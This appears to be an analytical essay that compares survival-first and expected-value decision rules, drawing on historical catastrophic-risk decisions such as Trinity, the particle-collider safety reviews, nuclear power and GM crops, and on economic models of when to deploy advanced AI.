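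Under Kirk's survival locality condition, two strategies are equally good if both have some chance of surviving for ever and their futures are the same given survival. Suppose two firms would earn identical profits if they survived, but one has a 99% chance of surviving and the other has a 1% chance. The condition ranks them equally. Any rule that puts survival first must rank the firm with the 99% chance higher, so the condition excludes the rule it is supposed to support.

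Kirk's sketch of the proof applies the condition only to strategies with equal chances of survival, which is more reasonable. But then another rule satisfies all the conditions:

> score = chance of survival × expected payoff given survival

This score ignores payoffs after failure and agrees with expected utility whenever the chances of survival are equal. But it can favor a lower chance of survival if the payoff is large enough. A 90% chance of surviving with a payoff of 120 scores 108, while a 99% chance of surviving with a payoff of 100 scores 99. So even the repaired conditions don't guarantee that survival comes first.

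A later result has a different defect: it assumes a sequence of rules in which smaller and smaller survival advantages outweigh any difference in performance, then concludes that small survival advantages outweigh performance. Kirk does acknowledge that bounded utilities and simple thresholds are coherent alternatives if people give up one of the assumptions.

Kirk's version of survival-first is also odd because it compares the chance of surviving the first period, then the second, and so on. Suppose strategy A guarantees survival for one year but gives only a 1% chance of surviving two. Strategy B gives a 99.9999% chance of surviving one year and a 99.99% chance of surviving two. Kirk's ordering ranks A higher, but a rule that maximizes the chance of surviving two years would choose B.

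Kirk applies the theory to bank runs, in which depositors who can't afford to wait withdraw early and cause the bank to fail. Suppose a depositor can take $100 now, or wait at a cost of $1 with a 10% chance that the bank fails and pays out only $40. Waiting has an expected payoff of 0.9 × $99 + 0.1 × $39 = $93, so the depositor withdraws. This is plausible, but the example works only because the depositor compares expected payoffs, including a payoff after failure, which Kirk says cannot be done without arbitrary assumptions.

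### Adding up lives

For humanity as a whole, the argument for putting survival first has mostly come from expected value itself, and Bostrom's case for maxipok depends on how many people could live in the future. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, quotes Bostrom's estimate that civilisation might one day support the equivalent of 10⁵² lives. Suppose that figure has only a 1% chance of being right. Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point then saves this many lives on average:

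> 10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰

(Bostrom gives the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which understates his own case.)

This argument assumes that saving twice as many people is always twice as good. Expected utility theory doesn't require that assumption, because its axioms allow the thousandth life saved to count for less than the first.

A powerful argument supports that assumption. Imagine 200 people trapped in a mine. One plan is certain to save 100 of them, chosen at random, and another has a 60% chance of saving everyone. The second saves 120 on average and gives each miner a 60% chance of living instead of 50%, so every miner would choose it. A rescuer who preferred the first plan because it guarantees some survivors would be acting against every miner's wishes. The economist John Harsanyi made the general point in 1955. If individuals and society all obey the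 axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's utility has to be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

The survival rule can go against everyone's wishes in the same way. Suppose a disease will kill 2% of people, nobody knows which, and a technology would prevent all those deaths but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Releasing the technology would halve each person's risk of death, but the survival rule, applied to humanity, forbids it.

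One objection to deploying the technology is that future generations, whom nobody has asked, would lose everything in the 1% of cases where humanity does not survive. A defender of expected value can include the value of those future lives in the sum. With enough future people, expected value also rejects the technology, so the two rules agree. The case for survival then depends on how many people could live in the future, as it did for Bostrom.

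### Improving the futures in which humanity survives

Once the argument depends on the value of the future, it matters what the future is like. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* separates the two effects that an action can have. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if people do nothing, and K₀ the average value of the future if they avoid it. If an action changes these to P₁ and K₁, it adds:

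> (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first part comes from making catastrophe less likely and the second from making the surviving futures better. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the future is worth 100 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Raising the chance to 81% adds 1 to the expected value. Making the surviving futures 2% better adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Under maxipok, we should choose the first project, although the second does more good. In the world-government case, the two parts are +1 and −5.

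Forethought's examples of the second kind of project include treaties that lapse unless governments renew them and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. These could prevent one generation from making bad arrangements permanent.

Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Almost the only way to do good would then be to shift probability from the near-worthless futures to the near-best ones. Bostrom suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would gradually approach the best one. Forethought replies that a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid finding out.

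The best use of resources might also be thousands of times better than ordinary uses, which would make any future that misses it nearly worthless by comparison. Even then, different groups could control different parts of space. If one group controlled 30% of the resources and used them in the best way, the future would get about 30% of the possible value, which is neither nearly worthless nor close to the best possible. This is a strong reply because people could influence those shares today.

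A commenter on the forum page for Forethought's *Against Maxipok* replied that most of the permanent arrangements people worry about would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been. They would then count as existential catastrophes, so anyone following maxipok would already try to prevent them. This reply keeps much of the maxim's practical advice, but it makes "survival" depend on a judgement about how good the future is.

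The plain survival rule has a worse problem with bad futures, because it counts any survival as a success. Forethought describes a future in which all the solar system's resources support beings who suffer terribly throughout very long lives. If ruin means only extinction, the rule ranks a 100% chance of that future above a 99% chance of a wonderful one.

### Tiny probabilities

If the value of adding lives has no limit, a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous good has a higher expected value than any guaranteed amount of good. Philosophers call this uncomfortable consequence fanaticism. Tarsney thinks a person may take such a long shot but is not obliged to. Forethought similarly argues that hardly anyone would trade a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy, free people for a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better.

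One way to avoid fanaticism is to put a ceiling on value, which some versions of expected utility theory already require. Peter Fishburn discovered that Leonard Savage's axioms, which derive both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices, force utility to be bounded. *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory* (Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2022) calls this a significant restriction in some applications. The pure survival rule can satisfy Savage's axioms because its utilities are 0 and 1, but a rule that adds up lives without limit can't.

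A ceiling on value creates its own problems. Suppose the value of a world with N billion happy people is N/(N + 10), which never reaches 1, and the choice is between adding 10 billion people for certain and a 60% chance of adding 30 billion. If nobody else exists, the sure option is worth 0.50 and the gamble 0.45. If a trillion happy people already live in distant galaxies, the gamble adds nearly twice as much value as the sure option. The right choice on Earth then depends on strangers whom it can't affect, which is hard to believe. A ceiling also makes little practical difference if the rest of the universe is heavily populated, because a short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight.

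Tarsney proposes another solution, which is that nobody should choose a stochastically dominated option. An option is stochastically dominated if another gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. This rule can settle more than it seems to, because it excludes more options when people are very unsure how much value the world contains apart from their choice.

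The table compares a sure gain of 1, an even chance of 3, and a one-in-a-million chance of 3 million. The value of the rest of the world is uncertain and follows a two-sided exponential distribution centred on zero, with an average deviation of 10 and a fairly high chance of extreme values.

| Total value of at least | Sure gain of 1 | Even chance of 3 | One in a million of 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
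| −20 | 93.9% | 94.1% | 93.2% |
| 0 | 54.8% | 56.5% | 50.0% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 8.0% | 6.8% |

The even chance of 3 is better than the sure gain at every level, so a rational person should take it. The long shot has twice the expected value of the even chance but is worse at all three levels in the table, so a person may decline it. The same reasoning could allow people to decline Bostrom's tiny reductions in risk. But this depends on the amount of background uncertainty, and if there were millions of times more of it, a rational person should take the long shot too.

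The survival rule is fanatical in a different way, because its fanaticism does not depend on an enormous payoff. Suppose a government can either end poverty and cure every known disease, or spend the same money on lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁵⁰. If nothing else affects survival, the rule requires lowering the risk, even if humanity could expect to last only another century.

Under expected value, some reductions in extinction risk are always too small to outweigh saving a billion people for certain. If the future contains 10⁵⁰ lives on average, the threshold is 1 in 10⁴¹, which is so low that someone who adds up lives without limit has little basis for calling the survival rule fanatical. The criticism is fair from someone who puts a ceiling on value, because the threshold can then be much higher. If the whole future is worth at most a thousand times as much as saving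 a billion people, the sure rescue is better than any reduction in extinction risk below 0.1 percentage points.

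## Earlier decisions about technologies that might have caused catastrophe

Physicists, regulators and plant breeders have made decisions about technologies that somebody thought could cause catastrophe. Hardly any of them named a decision rule, but we can compare their reasoning with the survival rule and with expected value by asking what they counted as ruin, how likely they thought it was, and what they hoped to gain.

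### The Trinity test

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb could set off fusion in the atmosphere (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Air is mostly nitrogen. If the bomb made some of it hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, the energy released might heat the surrounding air until the reaction spread across the planet and ended life on Earth.

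The reaction spreads only if fusion adds energy to the hot air faster than fast-moving electrons radiate it away as light, which escapes because air is transparent. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, concluded early on that the losses would exceed the gains and the reaction would die out.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a full version of the calculation in August 1946, a year after the test. Where they lacked measurements, they assumed the most dangerous case, such as nitrogen nuclei reacting about as readily as their size allows. The energy losses were still larger than the gains at every temperature. They concluded that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage.

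The margin shrank as the temperature rose, and at just over 100 billion degrees, energy losses were only about 1.6 times gains. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and the authors expected another kind of energy loss to stop the reaction even if one could. They still called for more work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Their caution was sensible, since eight years later the Castle Bravo bomb had a larger yield than predicted. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood found that igniting even an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the real one would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

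The 1946 calculation gives a ratio of energies, not a probability. The probability usually given for Trinity comes from Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, and people have since cited it as a model for limits on AI risk. In 1959 he told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Later accounts of her article disagree about the number. According to Nautilus, Compton would let the project continue only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and the scientists' estimate met that limit. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports that he calculated odds of slightly less than one in three million, which is about nine times lower.

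Nobody has produced a calculation for either figure. When the physicist H. C. Dudley repeated the story in 1975, Bethe answered that ignition had been impossible, not merely improbable. Bethe had sounded a little less certain just after the war, when he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", according to Time. In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) called public concern about chain reactions in air and water "very well taken" before examining it. Compton may have remembered a limit he had in mind, or Buck may have turned a physicist's reassurance into a number.

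If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, he was capping the chance of catastrophe. Maximizing expected value would have allowed a much higher risk, at least counting only people alive at the time. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is 6,900 expected deaths. The Second World War killed roughly 30,000 people a day, so by that measure shortening it by six hours would have justified the risk. Counting future generations could easily reverse that conclusion.

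The strict survival rule would have ruled out the test if the chance of catastrophe was above zero, unless refusing was also dangerous. Compton's remark about the Nazis suggests that he saw defeat as terrible but not as ruin. By July 1945 that comparison no longer applied, because Germany had surrendered and the gain from the test was an earlier end to the war with Japan. The simplest explanation for the decision is that the physicists had convinced themselves the chance was zero, in which case all the rules give the same answer. But before the underwater bomb test of 1946, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider.

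### Particle colliders

A similar question came up in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The main fear was that the collisions would create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert any ordinary matter they touched into more strangelets, and eventually convert the whole Earth. The benefit of running the collider was scientific knowledge, which had no obvious effect on anyone's survival.

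The laboratory asked Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek to review the danger. They argued from theory that dangerous strangelets almost certainly could not exist or form in the collider. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have been striking the Moon at comparable energies for billions of years without destroying it. The lunar evidence is incomplete because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might break up before doing any harm, while one made in a collider could be nearly at rest.

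Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz tried to put a limit on the chance of a catastrophe at RHIC by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of those collisions would produce slow strangelets, which would end up in stars and make them explode. Since astronomers see few such explosions, that chance had to be below about 1 in 50 million.

The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that this limit was far too weak for the stakes. He multiplied out the bounds for a population of 6 billion as follows:

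| Upper bound on the chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (the most cautious bound from Busza's group) | 60,000 |
| 1 in 50 million (Dar's group) | 120 |

No government would license an experiment that it expected to kill 120 people. At the Environmental Protection Agency's figure of $5.5 million per life, those lives are worth $660 million, roughly what RHIC cost to build. Kent argued that, to be consistent with existing policy on radiation hazards, the chance of catastrophe would have to be no more than about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, or one expected death in about 170,000 years, even if future generations counted for nothing.

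A defender of the collider can fairly reply that these figures are upper bounds, not estimates. Evidence that rules out any risk above 1 in 50 million is compatible with a risk of zero, and the theoretical arguments suggest that the real risk is much lower than the bound. Kent accepted that the safety case did not depend on the astronomical bounds alone. He objected to the claim that the bounds were reassuring enough by themselves, and he was right to object. Busza's group explicitly declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable or to weigh the probability against the harm, so they applied neither expected value nor the survival rule.

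Kent's objection relies on expected value, which shows how strict that rule can be when everyone's life is at stake. The survival rule is stricter. It would forbid the collider if there were any real chance of catastrophe, unless the knowledge gained made people safer in some other way.

The evidence from survival is also open to Tegmark and Bostrom's objection that only surviving planets have observers. They found a way around it in 2005. If catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, before a catastrophe had time to happen. Earth formed fairly late, and from this they calculated that natural catastrophes of this kind happen to a planet less than once in a billion years.

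CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published its own safety review in 2008 before starting the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). John Ellis and his co-authors estimated that cosmic rays hitting Earth had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes. Earth's survival alone is weak evidence of safety, because if each programme had a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the planet, Earth would still have a 37% chance of surviving them all. The evidence is much stronger when the rest of the universe is included, where they estimated that collisions equivalent to more than 10 trillion LHC programmes occur every second.

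Microscopic black holes needed a separate argument, because those made by cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth, while slow ones made in the collider could stay and grow. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. Old stars of both kinds exist, so any black holes the LHC could make must either be harmless or grow too slowly to matter. Theory also predicts that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. Independent arguments give some protection against a flaw in any one of them. The CERN review concluded that there was no danger, but gave no overall probability.

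### Nuclear accident goals

Regulators of nuclear power, by contrast, publish numerical goals and expect some accidents. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living nearby. Since Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, the plant could add at most 5 in 10 million. In practice, regulators look at how often the reactor core might be damaged. A common goal is no more than one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years, and an international advisory group recommended one in 100,000 for new plants.

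Suppose 400 reactors run for 40 years and exactly meet the goal of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Over those 16,000 reactor-years, the average number of accidents is 1.6, and the chance of at least one is about 80%. This risk is tolerable only because society recovers from such accidents, and nobody should accept it if one could end civilisation.

The record is somewhat worse than the goal. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Most of those reactors predate the goals, and Chernobyl's design would not have met them. The 2011 Fukushima accident forced more than 150,000 people from their homes and nearly ruined the plant's owner, which needed a government takeover to survive, but it did not ruin Japan.

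These goals combine a cap on risk with a judgement that the electricity is worth having. Refusing nuclear power can also cause harm, because coal and gas would generate much of the replacement electricity. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution. As long as no accident threatens society as a whole, the survival rule does not settle the choice, which then depends on comparing the harms and benefits of nuclear power with those of the alternatives.

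Although Taleb and colleagues are strict about avoiding ruin, they still think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is appropriate for small amounts of nuclear power, because scientists have studied the dangers extensively and the harm stays local. They would reconsider if nuclear power expanded so much that its risks were no longer local, and they note that some waste remains toxic for hundreds of thousands of years.

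### Genetically modified crops

They reach the opposite conclusion about genetically modified (GM) crops, because harm from a living plant can spread. A modified plant can cross with wild relatives, and nobody can then separate the two or recall the new genes. The same few crops also feed enormous numbers of people. By 2014, almost 90% of American corn and 94% of American soybeans were genetically modified, and corn products are in a large share of processed food.

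Breeders have altered crops for thousands of years, but Taleb and colleagues think the speed and scale of genetic engineering make it different. In traditional breeding, a harmful variety tends to fail where it appears. An engineer who moves a gene from a fish into a tomato skips that slow local trial, and farmers may plant the result across whole continents before anyone discovers a mistake.

Taleb and colleagues argue that uncertainty makes the probability of ruin larger, though they don't estimate that probability. For example, suppose outcomes are normally distributed and the expected outcome is three standard deviations above the level at which ruin occurs. The chance of ruin is then 0.13%. If the models are less reliable than people thought and the true standard deviation is twice as large, the chance rises to 6.7%. On this view, someone who distrusts scientific models should be more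 cautious about new crops.

The main weakness in their argument is the step from widespread harm to ruin. A harmful gene could spread across a continent and damage harvests for years without bringing humanity close to an unrecoverable state. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American corn crop because most of the hybrid corn shared a single vulnerability. Farmers had switched to resistant seed within about two years. That corn was conventionally bred, and so were the potatoes that failed in Ireland in the 1840s, which Taleb and colleagues use as an illustration. Both failures support growing a greater variety of crops, whether or not they are genetically modified.

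Researchers have also studied the particular hazards. Michael Crawley and colleagues planted GM and conventional versions of four crops in twelve natural habitats in Britain and followed them for ten years. In *Transgenic crops in natural habitats* (2001), they reported that the GM plants were no more invasive or persistent than the conventional ones, and that nearly all the populations died out within four years. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that food from existing GM crops was riskier to eat than conventional food. Traditional breeding is also less gradual than Taleb and colleagues suggest. Since the 1930s, breeders have used radiation and chemicals to mutate plant genes at random, and have released thousands of the resulting varieties.

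Taleb and colleagues would rightly answer that a few decades without harm prove little about a rare disaster. Crawley's crops were also not designed to survive in the wild, so a plant engineered to tolerate drought could behave differently. But the same answer applies to any new crop variety. Without an explanation of how a crop could cause unrecoverable harm, it is hard to see which innovations the argument would allow.

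The other dispute is about how much harm refusal would do. Taleb and colleagues call the appeal to famine deceitful and compare it to urging poor people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad policy, and point out that the United States makes fuel from more than 40% of its corn, enough to feed two-thirds of a billion people. They say that adding vitamin supplements to food is an alternative to golden rice, which contains a precursor of vitamin A.

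Those alternatives have not reached everyone. Vitamin A deficiency blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year, and about half of them die within twelve months. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay in introducing golden rice had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India over the previous decade.

That estimate can be used to calculate how likely ruin would have to be to justify refusing golden rice. Suppose the 7 billion people alive then had an average of 40 years left, or 280 billion years in total. Losing 1.4 million years is then as bad as a 1 in 200,000 chance of losing everyone. Someone who chooses by expected value and counts only the living should accept golden rice if its chance of causing ruin over the decade was below that threshold. A rice plant with two added genes seems very likely to meet that condition. Counting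 future generations would lower the threshold, perhaps by a factor of many thousands. Under the strict survival rule, the children's lives matter only if accepting and refusing the rice carry the same chance of ruin.

Taleb and colleagues also distrust new technology as a remedy for existing dangers, because it may create new ones. They prefer to remove the cause of the problem. This is good advice when removal is possible, but as a general rule it assumes that the remedy is riskier than the danger, and decision-makers have to find out whether that is true.

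### Engineered viruses and the value of science

Each of these cases concerned a single technology. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asked whether science as a whole is still worth speeding up if advances in biology will soon let small groups design deadly viruses. He compared the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year. The pause would delay the dangerous period, which he estimates will start around 2038, but it would also delay better medicine and higher incomes.

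He begins with a simple version. Imagine a parent whose child will be born just as the danger begins, and let d be the extra chance of dying in each dangerous year. Without the pause, the child and the grandchild are both exposed to one more year of danger, which costs 2d of a lifetime's wellbeing. The benefits of research take so long to arrive that only the grandchild receives them. Clancy estimates that they improve a lifetime by 0.125% through income and 0.261% through health. The two sides balance when:

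> 2d = 0.125% + 0.261%, so d ≈ 0.19%

The full model uses these inputs:

- Research takes 20 years to become useful technology and another 54 to reach the average person.
- A year without science eventually reduces economic growth by a quarter of a percentage point for one year.
- Science accounts for about 56% of gains in life expectancy.
- There is a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much, through advanced AI or some other upheaval, that past trends stop being informative.

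Clancy used a forecasting tournament to estimate the danger. In it, superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term questions, debated with specialists. The table shows the results from the version of his model that treats health more realistically. The return is how much good a dollar spent on science does, relative to giving that dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
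|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of death per year, d | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Return on science, ignoring extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Chance of extinction per year | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |

If there were no danger, the return would be 69. It falls to zero only if d reaches about 0.13%, more than three times the experts' figure. For disasters that leave civilisation intact, the case for science is therefore strong on either forecast.

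Extinction changes this because it also destroys whatever would have come later. Clancy measures the value of that future in years of the present world's wellbeing. Using the superforecasters' figures, a pause becomes the better choice if the future is worth more than about 19,000 such years, but the threshold falls to 95 years using the experts' figures.

Clancy's break-even values imply that, before counting extinction, a year of science is worth about 11 days of the world's present wellbeing on the superforecasters' figures and about 8 days on the experts'. This benefit can be compared with the expected loss from extinction, which is roughly the yearly chance of extinction multiplied by the value of the future, also measured in days of present wellbeing.

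| Value of the future | Expected loss, superforecasters | Expected loss, experts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.06 days | 8 days |
| 1,000 years | 0.6 days | 83 days |
| 100,000 years | 58 days | 23 years |

The answer depends mostly on whose forecast to believe and how much the future is worth. Clancy gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being right. In the tournament, people who were better at predicting what others would say tended to expect less catastrophe. Those most worried about AI also gave much higher chances of disaster from asteroids and volcanoes, which suggests a general pessimism. In an earlier study, specialists' forecasts for 2013 to 2022 implied 1.2 to 5.4 biological attacks, and there was apparently one. This evidence is thin, because the tournament had only 14 biosecurity experts and we may learn little about forecasts of extinction from forecasts of single attacks.

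Clancy also thinks there is a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, so that a pause would come too late, and a 50% chance that faster science would lead to defences sooner. Multiplying 25% by 50% twice, he gets about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction. He chooses not to convert this into an expected value because he distrusts models that go so far beyond experience. He advises speeding up science and reducing its dangers as two separate projects.

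Clancy acknowledges that a 94% chance that science does good isn't enough to decide the question for someone who maximises expected value. On his weights, the cases in which science is harmful contribute an average extinction risk of about 1 in 70,000. That risk alone would favour a pause if the future were worth more than about 2,000 years. But he gives equal weight to cases in which the experts are right and faster science makes extinction less likely. If that effect is equally large, the two cancel out, so the result depends on a 50:50 guess.

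Applying the survival rule doesn't require putting a value on the future, but it does require knowing how the danger ends. If the danger ends at a date that science does not affect, for instance because of advances in AI, pausing science for a year means one less year of danger, and the rule favours pausing. If it ends only when scientists develop good defences, the pause delays both its beginning and its end by a year, so the danger lasts just as long, and every other risk that science could have reduced lasts a year longer.

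## Deciding whether to deploy advanced AI

The writer Scott Alexander argues that people stake more on advanced AI than on nearly any earlier technology. He regards science and technology as excellent bets overall. Leaded petrol, thalidomide and ozone-destroying refrigerants turned out badly, but society mostly recovered from them, and the gains from other inventions were far larger. He draws on Kelly betting to argue that people should accept many such bets but never one that stakes everything, such as building a technology that could destroy the world, however good the odds.

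He compares ten technologies like nuclear power, each as likely to go badly as well, with ten like AI at the same odds. The first ten would probably leave a few people dead in accidents and everyone else safe and rich. With the second ten, everyone dies unless all ten go well, and the chance of that is:

> (½)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

The even odds do most of the work here. With the 1% risks in the earlier example of ten technologies, the chance was 90.4%.

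Alexander doesn't think people should refuse every bet of this kind. Even the first vaccination carried a tiny risk of creating a disease that killed everyone, and he finds it depressing to imagine that humanity never builds AI and dies of something else a century or two later. But he can't use Kelly's formula to decide which risks to accept, because it gives the same score to every bet that could lose everything.

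Alexander was answering the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who compares the case to the campaigns against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. Aaronson says the campaigners were certain they were saving the world, but by making reactors slow and expensive to build, they forced countries to burn more fossil fuel and so helped to cause the climate crisis. Alexander agrees about nuclear power, but replies that other technologies fail in limited and predictable ways, whereas a faulty AI might appear to work well until millions of copies were in use. This argument is about AI, and Kelly betting does not strengthen it. One reader also doubted the lesson from nuclear power, since reactors may have a good safety record partly because of heavy regulation and slow construction.

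Other readers objected that Alexander's argument assumes logarithmic utility, and that people who value every extra dollar equally should stake everything each time. This is a good objection, because long-run growth can't justify Kelly's stakes when a single bet can end the series. The acceptable risk then depends on how much better life would be if the bet succeeded.

### Growth against extinction

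Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts numbers on that comparison. He imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs, with a yearly risk δ of killing everyone. To keep the model simple, all the growth and danger happen at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile if:

> δ × v < g

Here g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year and economists typically value a year of life at around $250,000, so v is about 6. If δ is 1%, running the AI for another year brings an expected loss of life worth 6% of a year's consumption and a gain of 10%, so the AI should run. If δ is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, so people should shut the AI down immediately.

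As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and v rises. With a 1% risk, the AI should stop when v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on γ, the measure of risk aversion that Toda used, where γ = 1 corresponds to Bernoulli's logarithm.

| γ | Best running time | Consumption grows to | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
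| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, v rises by 4 only when consumption grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, so v rises by 4, from 6 to 10, when c reaches 1.57. Jones calls his values for δ "completely made up", and the results are best read as a warning about how much they depend on γ and δ.

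A second version of the model is closer to a decision about deployment. People face a single risk of extinction when they first use the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

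| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption adds little when γ is 2 or 3, because utility then has a ceiling. With a γ of 2 and no AI, welfare per person alive today is worth 325 years of present consumption. That rises to 342 years with 10% growth and 350 with infinite consumption. The highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption is therefore 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. Halving the death rate as well raises the 350 years to 467, because people can enjoy a good life for longer even when extra money no longer improves it.

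Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower these limits. If the AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount on later welfare approaches zero, because extinction would forfeit an endless future. If the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90% when there is almost no discounting. Jones shows the same effect in a simpler case. If the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, the total amount of life doubles, so someone who judges outcomes by that total would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

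Applied to humanity, the survival rule counts these benefits only if they reduce other dangers. Jones instead treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. He admits that many people see the two differently, which would lower the acceptable risk.

He also leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds this option to the model. A correction in August 2025 reported a calculation error of the kind Ord and colleagues warned about. The program had found pauses that were better than slightly longer or shorter ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, some pause is worthwhile in certain cases.

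### The interests of people alive now

Bostrom's maxipok principle puts humanity's survival first. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he instead counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field, to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

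His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person now has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching with a chance x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if:

> (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

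The 97% figure is the risk at which deployment stops raising life expectancy, not a risk that anyone should accept. It is based on counting a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He later accounts for this with a mild form of risk aversion taken from health economics, which is enough to reject the coin toss but lowers the limit in the simplest model only to about 93%.

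The survival rule's advice to an individual depends heavily on the time horizon. People who want the best chance of being alive in 200 years resemble Dubins and Savage's gambler, because refusing to deploy leaves them almost no chance and any gamble improves on that. If they instead want the best chance of being alive in ten years, they should refuse when the risk is above about 7%, roughly the share of the population that will die in that time without deployment.

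Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch. Waiting allows more research on safety, but people die in the meantime. The best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when safety progresses at a moderate pace, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and pointless if it is very slow. Discounting later years of life favours waiting, because it reduces the value of the centuries to come, but it can favour launching sooner if life after the launch would be much better than life now.

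He expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, because researchers can then study the real system. In many of his scenarios, developers should therefore build AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

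Tests can also show when to end the pause. In his model, a system with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 10% of the time. Tests like these can identify terrible systems but can't certify good ones. Suppose researchers think the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 20%. One pass lowers the chance that it is 20% only from 50% to 47%. If the possibilities were 10% and 99%, a pass would lower the chance of the higher figure from 50% to about 1%.

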